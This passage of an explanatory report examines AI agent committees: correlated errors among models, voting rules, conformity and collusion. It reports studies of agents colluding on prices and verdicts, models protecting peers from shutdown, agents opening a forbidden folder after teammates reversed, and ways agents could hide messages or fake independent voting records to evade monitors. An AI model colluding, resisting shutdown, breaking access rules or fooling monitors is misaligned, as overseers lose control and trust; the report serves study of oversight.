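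The Byzantine bound also does not ensure a good decision. He and Yu prove that agents can all follow the voting procedure, reach agreement and still approve an action that breaks the application's requirements. No rule that only counts their votes can exclude this without a further assumption about how often the agents make the same error.

The bound shows only that a suitable procedure exists, and agents left to themselves may not follow one. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) asked 15 agents using a small Llama model to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 while other agents tried to prevent agreement. In theory, the agents can still agree with up to seven adversaries. In one set of ten trials, they agreed seven times with no adversaries but only once with two.

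Software that removed the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them raised agreement to about 100%. It also worked in all ten trials of each test where it assumed six adversaries but there were none, two or four. However, these adversaries pushed towards the ends of the range, which are what the software removes. Anand and Pappas note that a subtler adversary could evade it.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (*Can AI Agents Agree?*, 2026) likewise found that agreement was unreliable even without adversaries, and less reliable in larger groups. Most failures were losses of liveness, through stalled discussions or timeouts, and adversaries steered the agents to a bad value less often.

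### Why a fixed number of faulty agents is a doubtful assumption

To use the Byzantine bound, a committee has to choose *f*, the maximum number of faulty members it will tolerate. The classical theory allows faulty members to collude and needs only this limit on their number, but a small limit is usually believable because members fail independently. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) states that the theory assumes independent failures, which is slightly inaccurate, and that this assumption is unsafe for agents built on related models.

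Suppose each of ten agents fails on 5% of decisions. If they fail independently, more than three fail together on about one decision in a thousand, so setting *f* at three looks cautious. If they all fail on the same decisions, each agent is still as reliable, but all ten fail together on one decision in twenty, so *f* is either zero or ten.

Measured failures can be close to that extreme. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a test in which two agents using the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their tasks. If their failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. One agent's mistake can cause another's when it hands over its work, but the failures were also strongly linked when the agents worked separately.

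The number of faulty members can also change while the system is running. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that one compromised agent can spread malicious intent to others that trust it, until the whole network is compromised. A committee that starts a discussion with one faulty member may therefore have five by the end.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports success far beyond the one-third limit. Its method weights agents' votes by measures of their confidence, and it performed well with 85.7% of the agents faulty, or six out of seven. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the worst possible adversary. The method also uses more information than a plain count, and it could fail if the faulty agents appeared as confident as the others.

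He and Yu would keep *f* as the allowance for agents that may do anything and add a separate one, *e*, for rule-following agents that might approve the same bad action. The quota then also has to exceed *f* + *e*. In a group of ten with one Byzantine agent and up to five others that share an error, a quota of seven would keep a bad action from passing. If all nine others might share the error, even requiring unanimity would not be enough to stop it.

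They recommend estimating *e* from tests with known answers and letting the estimate expire after a set period, typically 30 days, or as soon as any agent's model changes. Until the committee has a new estimate, it should raise the quota to *N* − *f* or refer the decision to a person.

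## Agents that share a base model and make the same mistakes

Suppose the release committee's six agents belong to six different principals but run on the same base model, and all six vote "yes" because they miss the same flaw. The count is correct, but it overstates the support for the release because the six votes largely repeat one judgment.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority on a question of fact is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and that each voter judges independently and has the same probability *p* of being right. If *p* is greater than one half, a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority, and that probability approaches 1 as the group grows. With *p* at 0.7, three voters reach a correct majority 78% of the time and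 eleven voters 92% of the time. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes a correct majority less likely.

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) describes independence as the assumption that needs most attention before anyone uses the theorem to claim that a group of AI systems is safe. Independence means that, on a question with a given correct answer, one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

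Even when the theorem's assumptions hold, a narrow win is only moderate evidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Before anyone sees the votes, the advisers' majority has a 93.8% chance of being right. If they split 8 to 6, that chance falls to 84.5%. A 6 to 4 vote gives the same 84.5%, because only the margin matters when voters are independent and equally reliable. If the release committee met these assumptions, and the release was beforehand as likely to be sound as not, the agents' win would make it about 84.5% likely to be sound.

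### The effective number of votes

Let *r* be the correlation between two agents' errors. It is 0 if the agents err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Now take *n* agents that are each right with probability *p*, and consider the share of them that are right on a given question. To find the variance of that share, add the *n* variances of the single votes and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances between them, then divide by *n*²:

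variance = [*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*] × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

With independent voters the second bracket equals 1. A correlated group's vote share therefore varies as much as that of a smaller independent group, whose size is the effective number of votes:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For the committee's six agents at *r* = 0.8, this is 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.8), or 1.2 votes. The 0.8 is illustrative, and measured correlations vary widely.

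| Correlation *r* | Six agents | Twelve agents | Limit as agents are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 12.0 | None |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

*Odds Law* (2026) notes that the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, however many agents vote. When the correlation is high, going from six agents to twelve adds almost no information.

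The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, so finding the probability that the majority is right takes a fuller model of how the agents err. In one simple model, each of the ten committee members is right 70% of the time. The six agents share a single judgment in 80% of cases and judge independently in the other 20%, so *r* is 0.8. Six matching "yes" votes then favour a sound release by odds of about 2.4 to 1, barely more than the 2.3 to 1 from one agent's vote. If the four people judge independently, their "no" votes favour an unsound release by about 30 to 1. The release passes by 6 to 4, even though the people are about 92% likely to be right.

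People's errors are correlated too, so the example overstates how much their votes are worth. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that ten human judgments on language questions were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. At the same correlations, four people would be worth roughly three independent votes. Six agents with the average correlation measured among the nine AI judges, 0.39, would be worth two, so the people would still be ahead, but by much less than in the example. The estimate for people is also probably too high, because the study treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct, so it couldn't detect a mistake that most people make.

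### Errors that more agents cannot remove

When agents' errors are correlated, there can be a minimum error rate that adding more agents won't reduce. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) derives this limit from a statistical model in which each agent has a hidden score on every question. The score combines a part shared by all the agents with a part specific to that agent, and the agent errs when its score falls below a threshold. The correlation between agents' hidden scores is called the latent correlation, *ρ*. It is usually higher than *r*, which is calculated only from whether each answer is right or wrong.

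If each agent errs with probability *ε*, less than one half, and every pair has the same positive *ρ*, the group's error rate approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*ε*) / √*ρ*)

as the number of agents grows. Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For agents that are wrong 20% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.55 gives a limit of about 13%, and one of 0.8 gives about 17%. The limit holds even for the best possible way of combining the votes, so a cleverer rule that sees only the votes can't beat it.

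The limit arises only if, in some cases, the shared part of the agents' judgment makes most of them wrong. *Odds Law* proves that if every agent remains more likely right than wrong on every question, correlation only slows the majority's convergence on the right answer. The same distinction applies when one model answers a question repeatedly. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), the accuracy of such a vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. If that answer is wrong for one release in ten, a vote among a thousand copies of the model will still wrongly approve or reject one release in ten.

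Raising the quota among the agents doesn't help much either. Suppose each agent wrongly approves 20% of unsound releases. Six independent agents would all approve an unsound release about 0.006% of the time. If they shared one judgment in 80% of cases, as in the earlier example, they would all approve it about 16% of the time. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves that as the latent correlation approaches 1, every quota for a committee of fixed size gives the same result as asking one agent. It also shows that if agents' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a split vote.

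### How often models make the same mistakes

The best evidence on copies of one model comes from Li and Hai, whose tests resemble a committee's vote because every answer was "approve" or "reject". They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on factual claims, solutions to math problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. When one model judged the same item several times with some randomness in its output, the latent correlation between its votes had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three votes from one model brought almost no benefit.

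The illustrative correlation of 0.8 is therefore plausible for copies that receive the same instructions and information. Agents belonging to six different principals would probably have different instructions, and perhaps different evidence, which could lower the correlation. Different instructions alone may not lower it much. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of repeated attempts at competition mathematics, found that giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy did not make the vote more reliable.

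Models from different developers also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. They used two public leaderboards:

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement when both models erred | 60% | 42.3% |
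| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 33.3% | 12.7% |

Sharing a developer raised models' agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 points on Hugging Face, after allowing for other factors. Sharing an architecture, which Kim and colleagues could examine only on Hugging Face, added 7.6 points. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two average models. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

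These figures can't be put into the formula for effective votes. In a yes-or-no vote, two wrong answers to the same question always match, so the number of effective votes depends on whether agents err on the same cases. But the leaderboard results suggest that models are prone to the same wrong answers, which would make them share errors in a yes-or-no vote too.

A newer paper, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), shows how shared mistakes affect a majority vote. It tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so the majority often outvoted models that were right.

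The majority still did better than 11 of the 15 models, which is useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which model is best. A few of the shared errors reflect problems with the test questions. Some of the hardest questions referred to documents the models hadn't received or to rulings made after their training, and one contained a mistake.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% if their errors had been independent. Weighting the judges by accuracy and other established methods of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of a panel of independent judges.

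The studies disagree about how much using models from different families helps. On medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues found latent correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. Li and Hai found an average of about 0.6 between families of open-weight models, which corresponds to an *r* of roughly 0.4. For bad proposals, the effect of a shared family was indistinguishable from zero once they controlled for model capability and task type. Among the nine judges, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93.

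Some of the apparent family effect may be due to capability. In the Colombian test, models of similar strength tended to answer alike, and Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini's than to those of another Claude model. Replacing five of a committee's six identical agents with strong models from other companies would probably make its votes somewhat more independent, but the gain would be far smaller than five extra independent votes.

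### Voting by model family

If several agents belong to the same model family, a committee could give that family a single vote. Bugaud (2026) tested this in *Hidden Clones* with 17 models that answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, but five were from one family, Qwen2.5-VL, so they could dominate an ordinary vote count.

Each family first chooses an answer by a vote among its own models, in which a model that is right with probability *p* has a weight of log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The families then vote on the chosen answers, and the same formula sets each family's weight from the accuracy of its internal vote. A family gets no extra weight for having many members, but one that is right 80% of the time counts about 3.4 times as much as one that is right 60% of the time.

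Bugaud compared this with ordinary weighted voting, in which all 17 models vote together with weights based on accuracy. The largest gains came on questions that the best model answered correctly but the ordinary vote got wrong. These made up 1.5% to 6.5% of each test, and family voting raised the score on them from zero to between 18% and 26%. Across all questions, however, it brought little or no benefit:

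| Test | Ordinary weighted vote | Family vote |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, general questions about images | 86.70% | 86.57% |
| TextVQA, questions about text in images | 85.87% | 85.27% |
| GQA, questions that combine several facts | 64.02% | 64.18% |

On VQAv2, family voting corrected 375 wrong answers but made 404 right ones wrong. It gave more influence to some families that had been wrong and were outvoted under the ordinary rule.

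Bugaud expects family voting to help when three conditions hold:

- Errors are more strongly correlated within families than between them.
- Every family is right more often than chance.
- The families differ in size, because otherwise an ordinary count already gives them similar influence.

The second condition failed on TextVQA, where two of the models were right less than half the time. On VQAv2, family voting beat the ordinary vote only 17% of the time in random groups of three models, compared with 73% in groups of nine. Another rule reduced the weight of large families without cutting each to one vote, and also took account of their quality. It did slightly better than ordinary voting on all three tests, by 0.17 to 0.31 points.

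Bugaud overstates what the method achieves by describing the eight family votes as effectively independent. The average correlation between models from different families was 0.53 on VQAv2. If the family votes were equally correlated, the eight would be worth about 1.7 independent votes.

Suppose four of the agents on the release committee run on one model and the other two run on two unrelated models. If each model family gets one equal vote, the agents' six "yes" votes count as three, so the four people can stop the release by 4 to 3. There is only weak evidence that this rule improves decisions in so small a group, and it takes votes away from principals who chose a popular model in good faith. A cap on each operator's votes wouldn't solve this problem, because six different operators can choose the same model.

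### When the agents agree because they are right

Agents may agree because the answer is clear and they all found it. Two agents that are each right 95% of the time will agree on at least 90% of yes-or-no questions even if their errors are independent. A committee that saw only the agreement might wrongly conclude that they were copying one another's mistakes.

The studies of correlated errors avoid this confusion by using questions with known answers. Kim and colleagues counted only cases in which both models were wrong, so agreement on correct answers couldn't raise their figures. The nine-judge study is more open to the confusion because its main tests treated the majority view of human annotators as correct. If the judges had agreed on a better answer than most annotators gave, the study would have counted it as a shared error. But on a separate test with fixed answers, the nine judges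 were still worth only 1.99 votes, so the use of annotators' answers doesn't explain the result.

Correlation removes most of the extra weight that comes from having six agents, but it doesn't make any of them less accurate, so a correlated group can still deserve to win. Suppose the six agents always vote alike and are right 95% of the time, while the four people judge independently and are each right 60% of the time. Taken alone, the agents' shared answer is 19 times as likely to be right as wrong, and a unanimous answer from the people is about 5 times as likely. When the agents vote one way and all four people vote the other, the agents are therefore right about 79% of the time. If each person is right 70% of the time instead, the people are right in about 61% of these disagreements.

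The objection may become stronger as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so extra votes add the least information when they come from the most accurate agents. Agreement is still informative, however. The nine judges were right on 90.9% of questions when they were unanimous, but only 63.1% when any of them disagreed. People on the committee therefore have some reason to reconsider when all six agents oppose them, though much less than six independent opinions would give.

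No one can tell from the votes alone which case the committee is in. A unanimous panel looks the same whether all its members are right or all are wrong, as Sasahara and colleagues point out. A long voting record is a partial check. Six independent agents that are each right 80% of the time would be unanimous on only about 26% of questions. If the committee's agents are unanimous nearly every time, they may share their errors, or the questions may have been easy. Testing the agents on questions with known answers can distinguish between these explanations, provided the questions resemble the decisions the committee makes.

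The committee can also look at the agents' reasons. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds the step where agents' arguments diverge and has another model compare the arguments from there. With small models, mostly on mathematics problems, this was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. On one set of school mathematics problems, it recovered the correct answer in 65% of the cases where the majority was wrong but a minority was right. The comparing model may share the majority's error, so a person who objects to a release has good reason to ask for a test of the disputed point as well as another model's opinion.

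### Judgment and authority

The agents' tendency to make the same mistakes supports a human veto only if the reason for the veto is that people may judge better. In that case, the four people can argue that the agents' six votes are worth little more than one, and that their own objections deserve more weight than the count gives them. This argument depends on evidence about both groups, and it weakens if the people share a mistake or if the agents prove far more accurate. It might justify further testing of the release more readily than a permanent right to block it.

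People may instead hold a veto because they have the authority to decide. They may own the company, be legally responsible for the release or have to live with its effects. A patient can refuse an operation even if six independent doctors correctly predict that it would help. This kind of veto doesn't depend on the agents making mistakes, so evidence that their errors are correlated doesn't affect the case for it.

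Authority can also be a reason to count the agents' votes separately, since principals who choose the same base model are still entitled to one vote each. Merging the six votes into one might improve a judgment about whether the software is safe, but five principals would lose their say over whether the company should accept the remaining risk. Condorcet's theorem doesn't help with the second question, because people can disagree about how much risk to accept without any of them being wrong.

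## Agents that coordinate or follow the majority

Agents with correlated judgments can vote alike without contact. Agents that can read one another's messages or votes can also coordinate or follow the majority, so a proposal can pass even though most members would have rejected it on their own.

### One vote each, cast as a bloc

Suppose the release committee has no copies or fake members. Its six agents belong to six different principals, and each has one vote. If every agent votes as it judges best, four vote "yes" and two join the four people in voting "no", so the release fails by 4 to 6. But the agents could agree beforehand to hold a vote among themselves and all follow the result. The four then outvote the two, all six vote "yes", and the release passes by 6 to 4, although only four of the ten members favoured it.

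In a large committee, a bloc with just over half of the votes wins every simple majority vote, and just over half of the bloc decides how it votes. Slightly more than a quarter of the members can therefore control the committee. The bound on fake voters doesn't prevent this, because every voter is genuine. Under a two-thirds rule, the people could still stop the release, but they couldn't pass anything the bloc opposed.

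Bloc voting can be legitimate, and political parties do it openly. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes collusion as a coordinated departure from rules or norms that benefits the participants at others' expense. By that definition, the agents' private vote is collusion only if the committee expects each agent to judge the release for itself. A committee that counts on people finding allies among the agents should state in its rules that each agent is expected to judge for itself.

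Idowu and colleagues say that collusion is easier when a few participants deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do and can punish anyone who stops cooperating. It is also easier when outsiders can't readily join. A small committee with a fixed membership and open ballots meets most of these conditions, so closing the membership to keep out copies may make it easier for the remaining agents to collude.

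Agents may also share an aim that no principal gave them. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes act to protect another model from shutdown without being told to. So when a committee votes on whether to stop an agent, the other agents voting may not be neutral.

### Collusion, conformity or coincidence

Collusion is explicit if the agents agree on it in messages, and tacit if they reach a shared advantage only by watching and responding to one another's moves. Agents can also conform to the majority without any shared advantage.

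Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion.

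The evidence for tacit collusion is weaker, because instances of one model often make the same choice without coordinating. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave a branch of their code the same name. Matching prices would be better evidence of collusion if the prices stopped matching when the agents could no longer see the listings, or if the agents punished a seller who undercut them.

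An experiment by Shi, Zhang and Yang, of Stanford and Georgia Tech, came closer to voting. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, in *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, reports that pairs of agents carried out ten tasks and accepted or rejected each other's work. Under the rules, an agent could accept work only after checking its partner's complete log, but agents could send at most 1,000 characters a turn and the logs averaged 5,289. An agent that obeyed the rules therefore had to reject everything and, since most of the work was correct, lose the bonus for accurate verdicts.

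The researchers found collusion in 94% of the series, but how it arose varied by model. Gemini 3.7 Flash usually negotiated openly. GPT-5.6 Luna more often gave way after its partner broke the rule and earned the bonus. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents typically ignored the rule without discussing it. It is doubtful whether this last pattern is collusion, because two agents that face the same temptation and reason the same way will both give in without coordinating.

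The verdicts alone don't distinguish these explanations, but a repeat vote without contact can help:

| Explanation for a bloc | Result when agents can't see or message one another | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated judgments | They still vote alike | The same mistakes on questions with known answers |
| Conformity | Agreement falls | An agent follows scripted votes in either direction, even with nothing to gain |
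| Tacit collusion | Agreement falls | Votes depend on how others voted before, and agents retaliate against one that breaks ranks |
| Explicit collusion | Agreement falls, unless the agents remember their deal | Messages that contain the deal |

Idowu and colleagues suggest including such replays in an audit. The replay should use fresh instances, since an agent that remembers a deal can stick to it without further contact. It also needs many repetitions, because an agent may answer the same question differently each time.

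### How strongly agents follow a majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia made the most precise measurements of conformity in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2026 under a slightly different title. They gave groups of agents a choice between two options, "k" and "z". All the agents in a group used the same model, and half started with each option. The software then repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the others' current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier turns, and the instructions didn't tell them to agree.

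Let *m* be the lead of one option, meaning the number of agents that support it minus the number that support the other, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone supports that option. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability that an agent chose the option was close to

P(*m*) = ½ [1 + tanh(*βm*)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia call *β* the majority force. At zero, an agent picks at random. In a group split 60 to 40, an agent with a *β* of 1 chooses the more popular option 60% of the time. With a *β* of 3.75, a value whose predictions fitted GPT-4 Turbo well, it does so 82% of the time.

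A small lead tends to grow if *β* is above 1 and to disappear if it is below. Complete agreement requires a higher *β*, because even when everyone else agrees, an agent still picks the other option with a probability of about *e*^(−2*β*). A group of *N* agents therefore has about *N* × *e*^(−2*β*) stray votes at any time, which is less than one only if *β* exceeds half the natural logarithm of *N*. That threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, *β* also falls as the group grows, so consensus eventually breaks down.

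| Model | Group size at which consensus breaks down |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku | No consensus in any of 20 runs with 50 agents |
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Consensus in all 20 runs with 50 agents; too expensive to test with more |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None found up to 1,000, the largest group tested |

A voting bloc could be larger than these sizes, because it can win without unanimity. If *β* is 1.5, a group of 50 agents is unlikely to reach full consensus, but about 93% of them settle on one side.

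De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested model versions dating from 2023 to June 2024. More capable models generally coordinated in larger groups, which suggests that newer models might too, but they didn't test any. The upper limits on group size hardly matter in a committee of six agents.

More importantly, the choice had no right answer, no stakes and no reward, so an agent had no reason to prefer "k" and gave up nothing by following the others. The results therefore don't show that an agent that had found a flaw in the software would drop its objection. They also don't show collusion, since the agents had no shared aim. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

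The researchers used letters because the models strongly preferred "Yes" to "No" when those were the names of the options. Randomly swapping the names removed the small bias between "k" and "z" but couldn't remove the bias toward "Yes". Real ballots use "yes" and "no", so a committee should check whether its agents still reject a bad proposal when the question is reworded so that "yes" means reject.

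Conformity can also help the people. Suppose the four people announce their "no" votes first and the agents are split three to three. An agent that leans towards "yes" sees seven "no" votes and two other "yes" votes. If the formula held for committees that mix people and agents, which the experiments didn't include, an agent with a *β* of 3.75 would switch to "no" about 98% of the time. But the people couldn't rely on its support, because it would switch just as readily to "yes" if the agents had voted first.

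### Majorities that outlast their cause

A follow-up study used options with real content. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels. They added a second number, *h*, for the model's own preference between the two:

P(*m*) = ½ [1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))].

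If *h* is large, the agents return to the option they prefer even when most of them start on the other side. But if *h* is small and *β* is large, a majority against that preference can last. With the model Gemma 3 27B, 50 agents that started evenly split always came to favour gender self-identification over classification by biological sex. When 45 of the 50 started in favour of classification by biological sex, nearly every run ended on that side. On renewable energy, agents using the same model returned to its preferred answer from every starting point tested.

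Such lasting majorities were possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. Simulations on 20 pairs per model started with 95% of the agents on the side the model didn't prefer. The theory correctly predicted which groups would stay on that side.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. On the question about gender, 35 stubborn agents changed the opinion of a group of 50, and the change lasted after their removal. On renewable energy, even 225 had no lasting effect. Adding 35 agents to a group of 50 is a large intervention, although the paper warns that "small numbers" of adversarial agents can tip a group.

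Removing fake agents from a committee may therefore not undo their influence. If copies take part in a discussion and the committee expels them before the vote, the genuine agents may keep the opinions they adopted during the discussion. It would be safer to start again with new instances that can't see the earlier votes.

### Teammates who change their minds

The security company Check Point ran an experiment that gave agents a clear rule and a reason to break it. The work was prompted by a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents set up their own message board. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* (Laurmaa, 2026) describes the results. Laurmaa is a research engineer at Check Point, which sells software for controlling AI agents, and the article ends by recommending one of the company's products.

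The researchers put an agent built on an unnamed "leading frontier model" on a finance team and told it not to open a certain folder. It needed a file from that folder to finish its report, so to follow the rule, it had to say it was stuck and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read updates from ten teammates. The researchers scripted all the updates, which let them change one thing at a time and repeat each condition hundreds of times.

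| What the teammates did | Runs in which the agent broke the rule | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% | 33% |
| Argued that the benefits outweighed the cost | 9% | 33% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% | 33% |
| One teammate promised to obey, then broke the rule | 48% | 33% |
| Four teammates did so | 74% | 44% |
| Eight teammates did so | 98% | 44% |

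The baseline differs because the researchers ran the tests in separate series. Arguments for breaking the rule made the agent more likely to keep it. The example of teammates who had changed their minds made the agent more likely to break the rule, although those teammates didn't ask it to do anything or give reasons.

Laurmaa suggests that a reversal may look like new information to the agent, whereas it recognises an argument as pressure. If so, the agent may have wrongly concluded that the restriction had ended, rather than wanting to fit in. In the few cases where it explained itself, it mentioned an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted, which is consistent with this reading. In more than 400 violations after at least one reversal, the agent never cited a teammate's behaviour as a reason, and in about 90% it gave no reason.

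The experiment didn't involve a vote, and it tested one model in one situation, which was tuned so that the agent would break the rule about half the time. Its finding about direct pressure may not apply widely. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports that in a test by the company AE Studio, agents broke security rules more often when other agents offered help in return.

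If reversals have the same effect in votes, an agent that announces a "no" and then switches could lead others to switch too, even if no argument would have persuaded them. The agents' stated reasons would not show this, so the people would need a record of every message and vote each agent saw before it voted, and the order in which it saw them.

### Secret and simultaneous ballots

Idowu and colleagues survey how people prevent collusion in markets and public contracts, and consider how the same methods might work for AI agents. They ran no experiments and discuss sealed bids rather than ballots, but their reasoning also applies to votes.

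In a simultaneous ballot, agents can't conform to each other's votes because they see none before casting their own. A secret ballot also hides who voted how afterwards, which makes deals harder to enforce. Sealed bids weaken cartels in the same way, because a member can undercut the agreed price without the others noticing in time to respond. If the release committee votes simultaneously but then publishes each member's vote, agents can't copy each other within that vote, but colluding agents can check that everyone kept the deal.

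In a small committee, the vote count can reveal whether agents kept an agreement to vote together, even if ballots are secret. If six agents agree to vote "yes" and the four people have announced that they will vote "no", a count of 6 to 4 confirms that every agent complied, while 5 to 5 shows that one didn't, but not which one. An agent might also prove how it voted by showing the others its log. The committee could forbid agents from sharing logs, but principals still need to see how their own agents voted. Idowu and colleagues add that agents that can't message each other directly might still signal through timing or small patterns in their output.

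Restricting discussion can also stop agents from pooling what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. After discussion, groups using Claude Mythos 5 voted for the right option about 85% of the time, and groups using other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups therefore shared or used their facts badly, but without discussion they couldn't have shared them at all. A committee could let agents exchange evidence without saying how they plan to vote, although an agent's choice of evidence may reveal its plan.

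Changing the membership is another way to disrupt a bloc. Idowu and colleagues recommend rotating agents, admitting new ones and mixing models, and cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which larger and more varied groups of language-model agents colluded less. A committee that wants to keep out copies can't let just anyone join, but it could draw its agents at random from a larger list of approved ones, so that the same six don't meet every time.

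### Monitoring for coordination

The committee could record the agents' messages, votes and stored memories, and have people or a separate overseer agent look for suspicious patterns. Idowu and colleagues would add audits at random times, so that agents can't behave well only when they expect a check. A simple method is to collect a private vote from each agent before the discussion and compare it with the final one. This would reveal whether the two agents that first opposed the release keep switching to the majority's side.

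A record of the votes doesn't show why agents agreed. They may have heard a good argument, followed the majority or kept a bargain. If all six agents voted alike from the start, the reason may be that they share a base model. Idowu and colleagues regard telling coordination from correlation as the fundamental difficulty in monitoring, and note that for new uses of AI nobody may know what uncoordinated behaviour looks like. The committee can estimate how agents behave without coordination by testing each one alone on similar proposals.

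Agents may also learn to avoid detection. They could hide messages in ordinary-looking text, or vote differently from each other on unimportant proposals so their voting records look independent. Examining only close votes would make the second tactic less useful, but a committee may have too few close votes to establish a pattern.

### Sanctions and the attribution problem

Sanctions aim to leave agents worse off if they collude. Idowu and colleagues list several that could apply to AI agents, including lower scores during training, loss of communication or tools, and temporary or permanent exclusion. They describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which pricing agents learned to collude. A penalty for charging more than the market average reduced collusion, and a large penalty nearly eliminated it. But that penalty was based on prices, which are easy to observe, and a ballot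 contains no comparable number that would show an agent had colluded.

The committee would also have to decide whom to punish, which Idowu and colleagues call the attribution problem. If two agents switch their votes after seeing that four others support the release, those two changed the result, and the other four may only have voted first. Investigators often can't tell from a model's internal workings whether it meant to coordinate. Responsibility could lie with the developer that trained the model, the principal that instructed the agent or the operator that let the agents see one another's votes.

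Wrongly suspending agents can change who controls the committee. If the committee suspends one of the six agents voting for the release, the release still passes by 5 to 4. If it suspends two, the vote ties at 4 to 4 and the release fails. Members on the losing side would therefore have a reason to accuse agents on the other side, so the people who want to veto the release shouldn't decide alone which agents to suspend.

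Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can also bring back an excluded agent by altering the model slightly and presenting it as new. They add that nobody has settled how much a model has to change before it counts as a different agent. Punishing the principal avoids that question, but it may be unfair to a principal who could not have foreseen what the agent would do.

### Rewards for reporting

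Competition authorities often offer immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses, so each member worries that another will confess first. Idowu and colleagues note that the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion this way. A committee could similarly let the first agent to report a deal keep its vote while the other agents in the deal lose theirs, or reward a separate agent for detecting collusion.

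Rewarding confession works best for explicit deals, because the agent has messages to hand over. An agent that has only followed the majority may have nothing to confess. Agents could also file false reports against opponents, or take turns colluding and reporting to collect the reward, and checking the reports may take more time than the committee has. There is also less reason to confess if an operator can replace a punished agent.

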